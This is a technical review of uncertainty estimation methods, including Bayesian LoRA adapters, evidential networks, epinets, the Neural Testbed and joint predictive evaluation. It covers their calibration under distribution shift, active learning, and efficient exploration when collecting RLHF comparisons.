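Laplace-LoRA had the lowest ECE and log loss on all six sets. Accuracy hardly changed, apart from small differences in both directions on computer science and engineering. The reported standard deviations for Laplace-LoRA are all zero, so its results may come from a single run. Still, its improvements in log loss are several times larger than the variation between runs of the plain model.

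Laplace-LoRA's corrected confidence is still poor on the distant subjects. On health, engineering and law, its accuracy was better than chance, but it remained so overconfident that its log loss was above the 1.39 that comes from giving all four options equal probability. A high enough temperature would have brought the log loss to 1.39 or lower on every subject, but finding that temperature would take labelled questions from the new subjects.

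This test doesn't include a temperature fitted on OpenBookQA. Yang and colleagues repeated it at the most accurate checkpoint, with the prior tuned on held-out data, and report that the Laplace methods still usually improved ECE and log loss. Averaging the last three checkpoints of one training run, which needs no extra training, came closer to the full Laplace approximation than the ensemble did, with a log loss of 0.80 on ARC-Easy and 1.74 on health. Restricting the Laplace approximation to the output layer's adapter gave almost no benefit under shift (0.99 and 2.05, respectively), so the uncertainty in the earlier layers was important.

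Samplawski and colleagues do test temperature scaling under shift. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight vision-language model to answer yes-or-no questions about medical scans, then added increasing noise to the test images. Accuracy and log loss got much worse for every method. At the highest noise level, plain LoRA still assigned high confidence to its wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, Laplace-LoRA and the training-free method assigned much lower confidence to theirs. Temperature scaling was competitive with them. However, a model should also be confident when it is right, and this measure covers only wrong answers, so a model that was unsure of everything would do just as well on it.

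Temperature scaling does better here than in the satellite-image study discussed earlier, where a temperature fitted on clean images barely helped under cloud. This is probably because the satellite models were well calibrated on clean images, which left little for a temperature to correct, whereas fine-tuned language models are often overconfident before any shift. A temperature that corrects this overconfidence also lowers the model's confidence on shifted data.

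In another test, the researchers trained some models to evaluate logic circuits drawn as diagrams and others to evaluate the same kind of problem written as formulas, then tested each model on the other format. Models trained on diagrams transferred well and models trained on formulas did not, whichever training method the researchers used. Bayesian adapters can change how confident a model is on a new format, but in this test they did not help models trained on formulas solve problems drawn as diagrams.

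The clearest benefit came when the model chose its own training data. Each model started with ten labelled examples, then repeatedly selected ten more to be labelled and was retrained from scratch. The Bayesian methods selected examples on which their sampled networks disagreed, measured by mutual information, while plain LoRA selected those with the highest entropy. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had lower log loss than plain LoRA, and ScalaBL did especially well. But these methods generally do better on small training sets anyway, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing better examples.

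### A comparison from outside the Bayesian adapter literature

Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, tested Laplace-LoRA, dropout and ensembles as baselines for a method of their own. Their method leaves the fine-tuned model alone and rescales its logits $z$. A small network looks at the model's last hidden features and outputs a distribution over a positive scale $A$. For each scale drawn from it, the method computes

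$$\alpha_k = \log(1 + e^{A z_k}) + b_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\sum_j \alpha_j}.$$

The values $\alpha_k$ define a Dirichlet distribution over sets of class probabilities. A larger total means stronger evidence for the prediction. The final prediction averages $p$ over several scales. This is close to temperature scaling with a random, input-dependent temperature, and it needs only one pass through the large model.

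Chun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA or on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and used MMLU questions in three subjects as out-of-distribution data. They report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which measures how well the model's confidence separates two groups. The groups are right and wrong answers in the middle two columns below, and in-distribution and MMLU questions in the last two.

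| Method | OpenBookQA, right or wrong | RACE, right or wrong | OpenBookQA or MMLU | RACE or MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 96.9% | 97.1% | 89.8% | 96.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 94.5% | 96.7% | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 97.2% | 96.9% | 89.0% | 96.6% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 51.3% | 65.0% | 24.7% | 25.2% |
| Evidential network | 97.2% | 97.6% | 91.7% | 96.8% |

Taken at face value, this is a disastrous result for Laplace-LoRA, but the numbers can't be right. If a share $a$ of the answers is correct, the worst possible ranking, with every wrong answer placed above every right one, still has an AUPR of

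$$1 + \frac{1-a}{a}\log(1-a).$$

The Laplace-LoRA model answered 86.1% of the OpenBookQA questions correctly, so even the worst possible ranking would score about 68%. The reported score is 51.3%, and the reported score for RACE is also lower than any ranking could produce. The most likely explanation is an error in running or scoring the method.

The other rows show that plain confidence was a strong baseline and that neither dropout nor the ensemble consistently improved on it. The ensemble was also less accurate than the single model on OpenBookQA (83.5% against 87.1%), which suggests that its members were poorly trained. The evidential network improved detection of the MMLU questions by 1 to 2 points, but its developers ran the comparison. AUPR depends only on the order of the scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of these methods improved calibration under shift.

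### What these posteriors leave out

The adapter methods treat the pretrained weights as known exactly. If a model learned something false about medicine in pretraining, every sampled adapter starts from the same error. The samples will disagree about it only if the fine-tuning data leave the relevant part of the adapter uncertain, which has little to do with whether the model learned something true. This may partly explain why Laplace-LoRA stayed overconfident on law and engineering, subjects about which OpenBookQA's elementary science questions provide almost no information.

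The uncertainty that remains is also narrow. In BLoB, the random part of each layer's output is $B$ multiplied by a vector of eight numbers, so it can vary in only 8 of 4,096 directions. ScalaBL and the training-free method have the same limit. Laplace-LoRA lets $B$ vary too, but its linear approximation holds only for small changes around one set of fine-tuned weights. None of these posteriors covers the solutions that fine-tuning from a different seed might have found.

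IVON can estimate uncertainty for every weight when used in pretraining, but a single run still covers only one region of the loss surface. Training several IVON networks covers more regions and gave lower log loss than a plain ensemble on CIFAR-10. Doing this with a large language model would mean pretraining it several times, which is the expense adapters were meant to avoid.

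## What does a joint prediction reveal that a calibrated single prediction does not?

Almost every test discussed so far scores marginal predictions, which cover one input at a time. These scores can't measure how uncertainty about one label is related to uncertainty about another. A joint prediction includes this information because it assigns a probability to every combination of labels for several inputs.

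### Two coins

Suppose one forecaster knows her coin is fair, and another knows that his coin always lands the same way, but not which way. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. Over many coins of each kind, both are right half the time, so both have an ECE of zero. Their log loss and Brier score per toss are also identical, and temperature scaling would not change either forecast.

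Now suppose each coin lands heads ten times in a row. The joint log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the whole sequence:

$$-\log(0.5^{10}) = 6.93 \;\;\text{(fair coin)}, \qquad -\log(0.5) = 0.69 \;\;\text{(same side every time)}.$$

A mixed sequence would have given the second forecaster an infinite log loss, so the score also penalises anyone who assumes a connection that doesn't exist.

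The joint prediction also determines what each forecaster learns from the first toss. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a second head after a first is $P(\text{HH})/P(\text{H})$. That is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for the forecaster with the fair coin and 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the other. One toss removes all of the second forecaster's uncertainty, which is epistemic, but none of the first's, which is aleatoric.

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar pair of coins to show why this matters for decisions. Suppose someone wants as many heads as possible and can choose which coin to toss each time. The best plan is to toss the unknown coin first, keep tossing it if it lands heads, and otherwise switch to the fair one. Over ten tosses this gives 7.25 heads on average, compared with 5 from the fair coin alone. Someone who knew only the single-toss probabilities would have no reason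 to try the unknown coin, because they are the same for both.

The two ensembles from the start of this report differ in the same way. The members of one gave class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and both members of the other gave it 0.7. Suppose two people label the input independently. The first ensemble's probability that both choose A is $(0.9^2 + 0.5^2)/2 = 0.53$, and the second's is $0.7^2 = 0.49$. The extra 0.04 is the variance of the members' probabilities for A. For two different inputs, the extra term is a covariance:

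$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(x_1)\,p_m(x_2) = \bar{p}(x_1)\,\bar{p}(x_2) + \text{Cov}_m\bigl[p_m(x_1),\, p_m(x_2)\bigr].$$

Disagreement on single inputs gives only the variances. The covariance shows whether learning one label should change the prediction for the other.

### What joint predictions guarantee

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, prove that accurate joint predictions are enough for good decisions. Let an action $a$ earn a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on several labels. If $P$ is the exact posterior prediction for those labels and $\hat{P}$ an approximation, then the action $\hat{a}$ that looks best under $\hat{P}$ satisfies

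$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}(\hat{a})] \;\geq\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}(a)] - \sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{KL}(P \,\|\, \hat{P})\bigr]}.$$

With an expected divergence of 0.02, for example, the chosen action earns at most 0.2 less than the best one.

Accurate marginal predictions carry no such guarantee. In the simplest version of the counterexample, two labels always match, and a gambler who bets on both wins only if exactly one bet is right. Betting on opposite outcomes therefore always wins. Someone who treats the labels as independent expects every pair of bets to win half the time, so they have no reason to choose opposite outcomes. In this example, the loss from that mistake shrinks as the number of labels grows. With ten labels, a random choice already earns 0.9 out of a possible 1. The theorem shows that marginal predictions can be inadequate, but not that relying on them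 usually leads to large losses.

### A network with a random index

An epistemic neural network takes a second input besides $x$, a random index $z$ drawn from a fixed distribution. Its joint prediction for inputs $x_1, \dots, x_\tau$ multiplies the probabilities of the individual labels for one value of $z$, then averages over $z$:

$$\hat{P}(y_1, \dots, y_\tau) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\prod_{t=1}^{\tau} p(y_t \mid x_t, z)\right].$$

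All the inputs share the same $z$, which connects their labels. If the network's output does not depend on $z$, the formula reduces to a product of separate predictions. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) explains that an ensemble is a special case in which $z$ is a member's number, drawn with equal probability from 1 to $K$. Any Bayesian neural network also fits the definition, with $z$ determining which weights to sample.

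The converse does not hold, because $z$ can change the output without changing the main network's weights. The epinet uses this freedom. It is a small network attached to an ordinary one, and its output is added to the logits:

$$f(x, z) = \underbrace{\mu(x)}_{\text{base network}} + \underbrace{\sigma^L(\phi(x), z)}_{\text{small, trainable}} + \underbrace{\sigma^P(\phi(x), z)}_{\text{small, random, fixed}}$$

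Here $\phi(x)$ stands for features taken from the base network, usually those of its last layer. For a pretrained image classifier, the procedure is:

1. Freeze the base network and pass the image through it once to get its logits and features.
2. Draw $z$, a vector of 30 Gaussian random numbers.
3. Feed the features and $z$ to the trainable network. It outputs 30 numbers per class, and their sum weighted by $z$ is the correction to that class's logit. Add the correction from the fixed network.
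4. During training, compute the ordinary log loss for a few draws of $z$ and update only the trainable network.
5. At test time, repeat steps 2 and 3 for many draws of $z$ and apply the joint formula.

The fixed network acts as a prior. Before training, its random weights make the logits vary with $z$ on every input. Training adjusts the other small network to cancel this variation where it conflicts with the labels, but the variation remains where the data provide little information. Osband and colleagues proved that a version of this procedure approaches the exact Bayesian answer as $z$ gets longer, but only for linear models with Gaussian noise. For deep networks, the evidence for the epinet is experimental.

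### The Neural Testbed

To measure joint predictions against a known truth, Osband and colleagues generated artificial classification problems. In each one, a small random network assigns two classes to points in the plane, with one of three levels of noise. The method under test trains on between 1 and 1,000 labelled points. The score is its excess log loss over a predictor that knows the true probabilities $P^*$:

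$$d_\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P^*(y_1, \dots, y_\tau)}{\hat{P}(y_1, \dots, y_\tau)}\right]$$

Setting $\tau = 1$ tests marginal predictions and $\tau = 10$ tests joint ones. These are the results for six of the seven methods, after tuning:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Marginal error, $d_1$ | Joint error, $d_{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
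| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.3% | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational inference | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with random priors | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The first five methods are almost indistinguishable on single inputs. A single network treats inputs as independent, so its joint error should be roughly ten times its marginal error. The deep ensemble has about the same ratio, so its members' disagreement contributed almost nothing to its joint predictions. This agrees with Abe and colleagues' warning against reading disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Any gain from using more than ten members was within the margin of error. Adding a fixed random network to each member, as in the epinet, lowered the joint error by a quarter and left the marginal error about the same, with most of the benefit on small training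 sets. Langevin sampling, which approaches the exact posterior given enough computation, did best but took orders of magnitude longer.

The researchers then checked whether better joint predictions led to better decisions. A learner repeatedly chose among 1,000 options with unknown chances of a reward. In each round it drew one $z$ and picked the option that looked best under that draw, a strategy called Thompson sampling. The researchers measured how much total reward each method lost over 50,000 rounds compared with always choosing the best option. This loss was highly correlated with the method's joint error on the Testbed, but not significantly correlated with its marginal error.

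*Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes the Testbed as a sanity check made of small, artificial tasks. The tested networks also had the same design as the ones that generated the data. Osband and colleagues suggest this match is one reason ensembles did not improve marginal predictions on the Testbed, though they do elsewhere.

### Choosing test inputs that are related

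Points in the plane are often close together, so their labels are related, but ten photographs drawn at random usually have little in common. A joint score for the photographs is therefore close to the sum of ten marginal scores. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bag of coins, each with its own unknown bias. Ten random draws from a bag of 1,000 coins have less than a 5% chance of including the same coin twice, so a forecaster who learns nothing from past tosses will score almost as well as one who learns from them. In a logistic regression with five input dimensions, even batches of 10,000 test points did not clearly separate the best possible predictor from one that always gave 50–50.

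Their solution, dyadic sampling, draws two inputs at random and fills a batch of ten by picking one of the two each time. The batch then contains repeats, whose labels are related, and usually two different inputs. Repeating a single input would not be enough, because a forecaster who believed that every coin in the bag had the same bias would get a perfect score on repeats of one coin but would wrongly apply what he learned from it to the others.

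With this sampling, the differences between methods also appeared on ten real datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. After tuning, the seven methods had statistically indistinguishable marginal scores but very different joint ones. The joint scores correlated with those on the Testbed at 0.94.

### One epinet against a hundred networks

On ImageNet, Osband and colleagues trained 100 separate 50-layer residual networks and combined them into ensembles of up to 100 members. They also trained single residual networks of 50 to 200 layers and added an epinet to each.

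The epinet barely changed the marginal predictions. For a given number of weights, a deeper single network improved them more than an ensemble did. Abe and colleagues' experiment lacked this size-matched comparison, which supports their conclusion. On joint predictions, however, ensembles had lower log loss than single networks, and a single network with an epinet had far lower loss than even the ensemble of 100 networks.

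It achieved this with fewer weights than two ensemble members. Training the epinet took 9 passes through the data, compared with 90 for each residual network. Even with 1,000 draws of $z$ per image, the epinet accounted for less than half of the computation, because the base network runs only once. Four other single-model methods, including dropout and the Gaussian-process layer used in Plex, also did worse on joint predictions.

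The comparison did not include ensembles with random priors, which had done much better than plain ones on the Testbed. The test's repeated images may also favour the epinet. Each ImageNet photograph has one recorded label, so all its copies in a batch share that label. A plain network that gives the true class a probability of 0.7 has a log loss of 0.36 per copy, or 1.78 for five copies.

Suppose the network also receives a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each image but shared by its five copies. The network gives the true class a probability of 1 if the number is below 0.7, and otherwise predicts another class. Its average probability for the true class is still 0.7, but its joint log loss for the five copies is only 0.36, although it has learned nothing new about the image.

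Osband and colleagues recognised that a method could exploit the repetition, so they reran the test with random crops and flips of the two images. The epinet still won by a wide margin. But two crops of one photograph are much more alike than two photographs of the same kind of object, so neither version tests whether a model's uncertainty is correlated correctly across different images.

Two further results suggest that the repetition matters. A heteroscedastic last layer, which is meant to model label noise rather than uncertainty that more data would reduce, came close to the ensemble of 100 on joint log loss. A temperature below 1, which sharpens the prediction for each $z$, also improved the epinet's joint score much more than its marginal score. The ImageNet result is therefore good evidence that an epinet can replace an ensemble on this test, but weaker evidence that the epinet represents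 uncertainty that more data would reduce.

### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning is a more direct test, because it measures whether uncertainty estimates help a model learn from fewer labels. If we choose the inputs with the highest entropy, many will be like the fair coin and stay ambiguous no matter how many labels we collect. A method that separates the two kinds of uncertainty can instead choose inputs whose labels will change its predictions.

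*Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2022) applies epinets to this problem with BERT and GLUE, a collection of language tasks. Its baseline is unusually demanding because the researchers tuned ordinary fine-tuning separately for each fraction of a task's data. They consider the result an upper bound on what any method can reasonably achieve without choosing its examples. This baseline avoids a problem with the active learning test of Bayesian adapters discussed earlier, in which the Bayesian methods might have won only because they do better on small training sets.

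### Choosing which answers to compare

Collecting human feedback on language models also requires deciding which responses people should compare. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two responses to a prompt. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce responses with higher predicted rewards. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), by Vikranth Dwaracherla and colleagues, used uncertainty to guide which responses to compare. According to a follow-up from the same group at Google DeepMind, this significantly improved the reward model but left the language model itself unchanged.

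In that follow-up, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated both models as the choices came in. They used Gemma, a language model with 9 billion weights, and attached 100 small networks to the reward model's last layer. Each pairs a trainable network with a fixed random one, and together they add less than 5% to the number of weights. For each prompt, the method works as follows:

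1. Sample 16 responses from the current language model.
2. For every pair of responses, have each of the 100 networks predict the probability that a rater will prefer the first.
3. Ask for a choice on the pair whose predicted probabilities have the highest variance.
4. Update the reward model, its small networks and the language model.

One of their prompts asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Raters might well split 50–50 on the first pair, but their choices would teach the model nothing. A calibrated probability of 0.5 doesn't show whether asking a rater about a pair would be informative.

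With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched standard RLHF trained on 200,000. Exploration accounts for only part of this tenfold gain, because the standard method collects all its comparisons using the original language model, while the new one updates the model as it goes. Asghari and colleagues report that updating and exploration each helped a great deal. Their version that updates the model but chooses pairs at random is the fairer baseline for judging exploration.

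They also project that a million choices would match a billion under standard RLHF. This extends the standard method's curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 choices in the experiment. The choices were simulated by a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The same reward model judged the final responses, so learning its quirks would have counted as an improvement.

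Theoretical work has examined which uncertainty to target. Suppose a reward model can't tell whether two responses deserve rewards of 1 and 2 or of 4 and 5. Each reward is very uncertain, but the second response is better either way, so there is no point in asking which is better. The variance of the difference depends on the covariance, which separate predictions don't provide:

$$\text{Var}[r_1 - r_2] = \text{Var}[r_1] + \text{Var}[r_2] - 2\,\text{Cov}[r_1, r_2]$$

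*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that some existing strategies can explore inefficiently and proposes exploring to reduce uncertainty in the reward differences that matter most for improving the language model. Its guarantees apply to a simplified setting without prompts.

### Who needs joint predictions under shift?

Most users need only marginal predictions. A clinician who reads one scan, or a system that passes its least certain cases to a person, uses a probability for each case separately. Most reliability benchmarks also test marginal predictions, and in Plex the main exception is the active learning task. Joint predictions matter when a decision depends on several outcomes together, or when one answer will inform later choices.

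Distribution shift can make a decision depend on the joint prediction because it often affects many inputs at once. Suppose a hospital installs a new scanner and its classifier is 90% confident on each of 100 scans. If the errors are independent, the hospital can expect about 10 errors, and more than 20 would be very unlikely. But there might be a 90% chance that the classifier is right on every scan and a 10% chance that it is wrong on every scan. The confidence on each scan and the expected number of errors are the same, but now checking a single scan would reveal whether to trust the rest.

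Researchers have rarely tested joint predictions under shift. In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) tested the ImageNet epinets and ensembles of up to 30 networks on three sets of images. The first contains photographs chosen because a 50-layer residual network misclassified them, the second contains artificially corrupted images, and the third contains images of objects outside the ImageNet classes.

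The epinets had much lower joint log loss than the ensembles on the first two sets, but did little to improve ordinary reliability. Their accuracy stayed below 10% on the misclassified photographs, and their marginal log loss on corrupted images was no better than that of the networks they were attached to. They were only slightly better than chance at detecting the unfamiliar objects. The plain networks and ensembles were more confident on those objects than on ordinary images. Lu and colleagues conclude that the epinet needs a stronger prior, one that allows for inputs from outside the training distribution.

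In this study, the ensembles' calibration on corrupted images surprisingly got worse as members were added, whereas in 2019 an ensemble of ten had been the best calibrated method. The difference may arise because the networks were trained on softened labels, which discourage very confident predictions, and averaging lowers confidence further. The best temperature for the ensembles on ordinary images was below 1, which suggests that they were underconfident. Applying that temperature also improved the calibration of the larger ensembles on corrupted images.

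The joint scores in this study also come from batches that repeat the same two images, so they don't address the hospital's problem. A test of that problem would need to use batches of different images that share a source of shift, such as scans from one new machine, and check whether labels for a few images improve the predictions for the rest.
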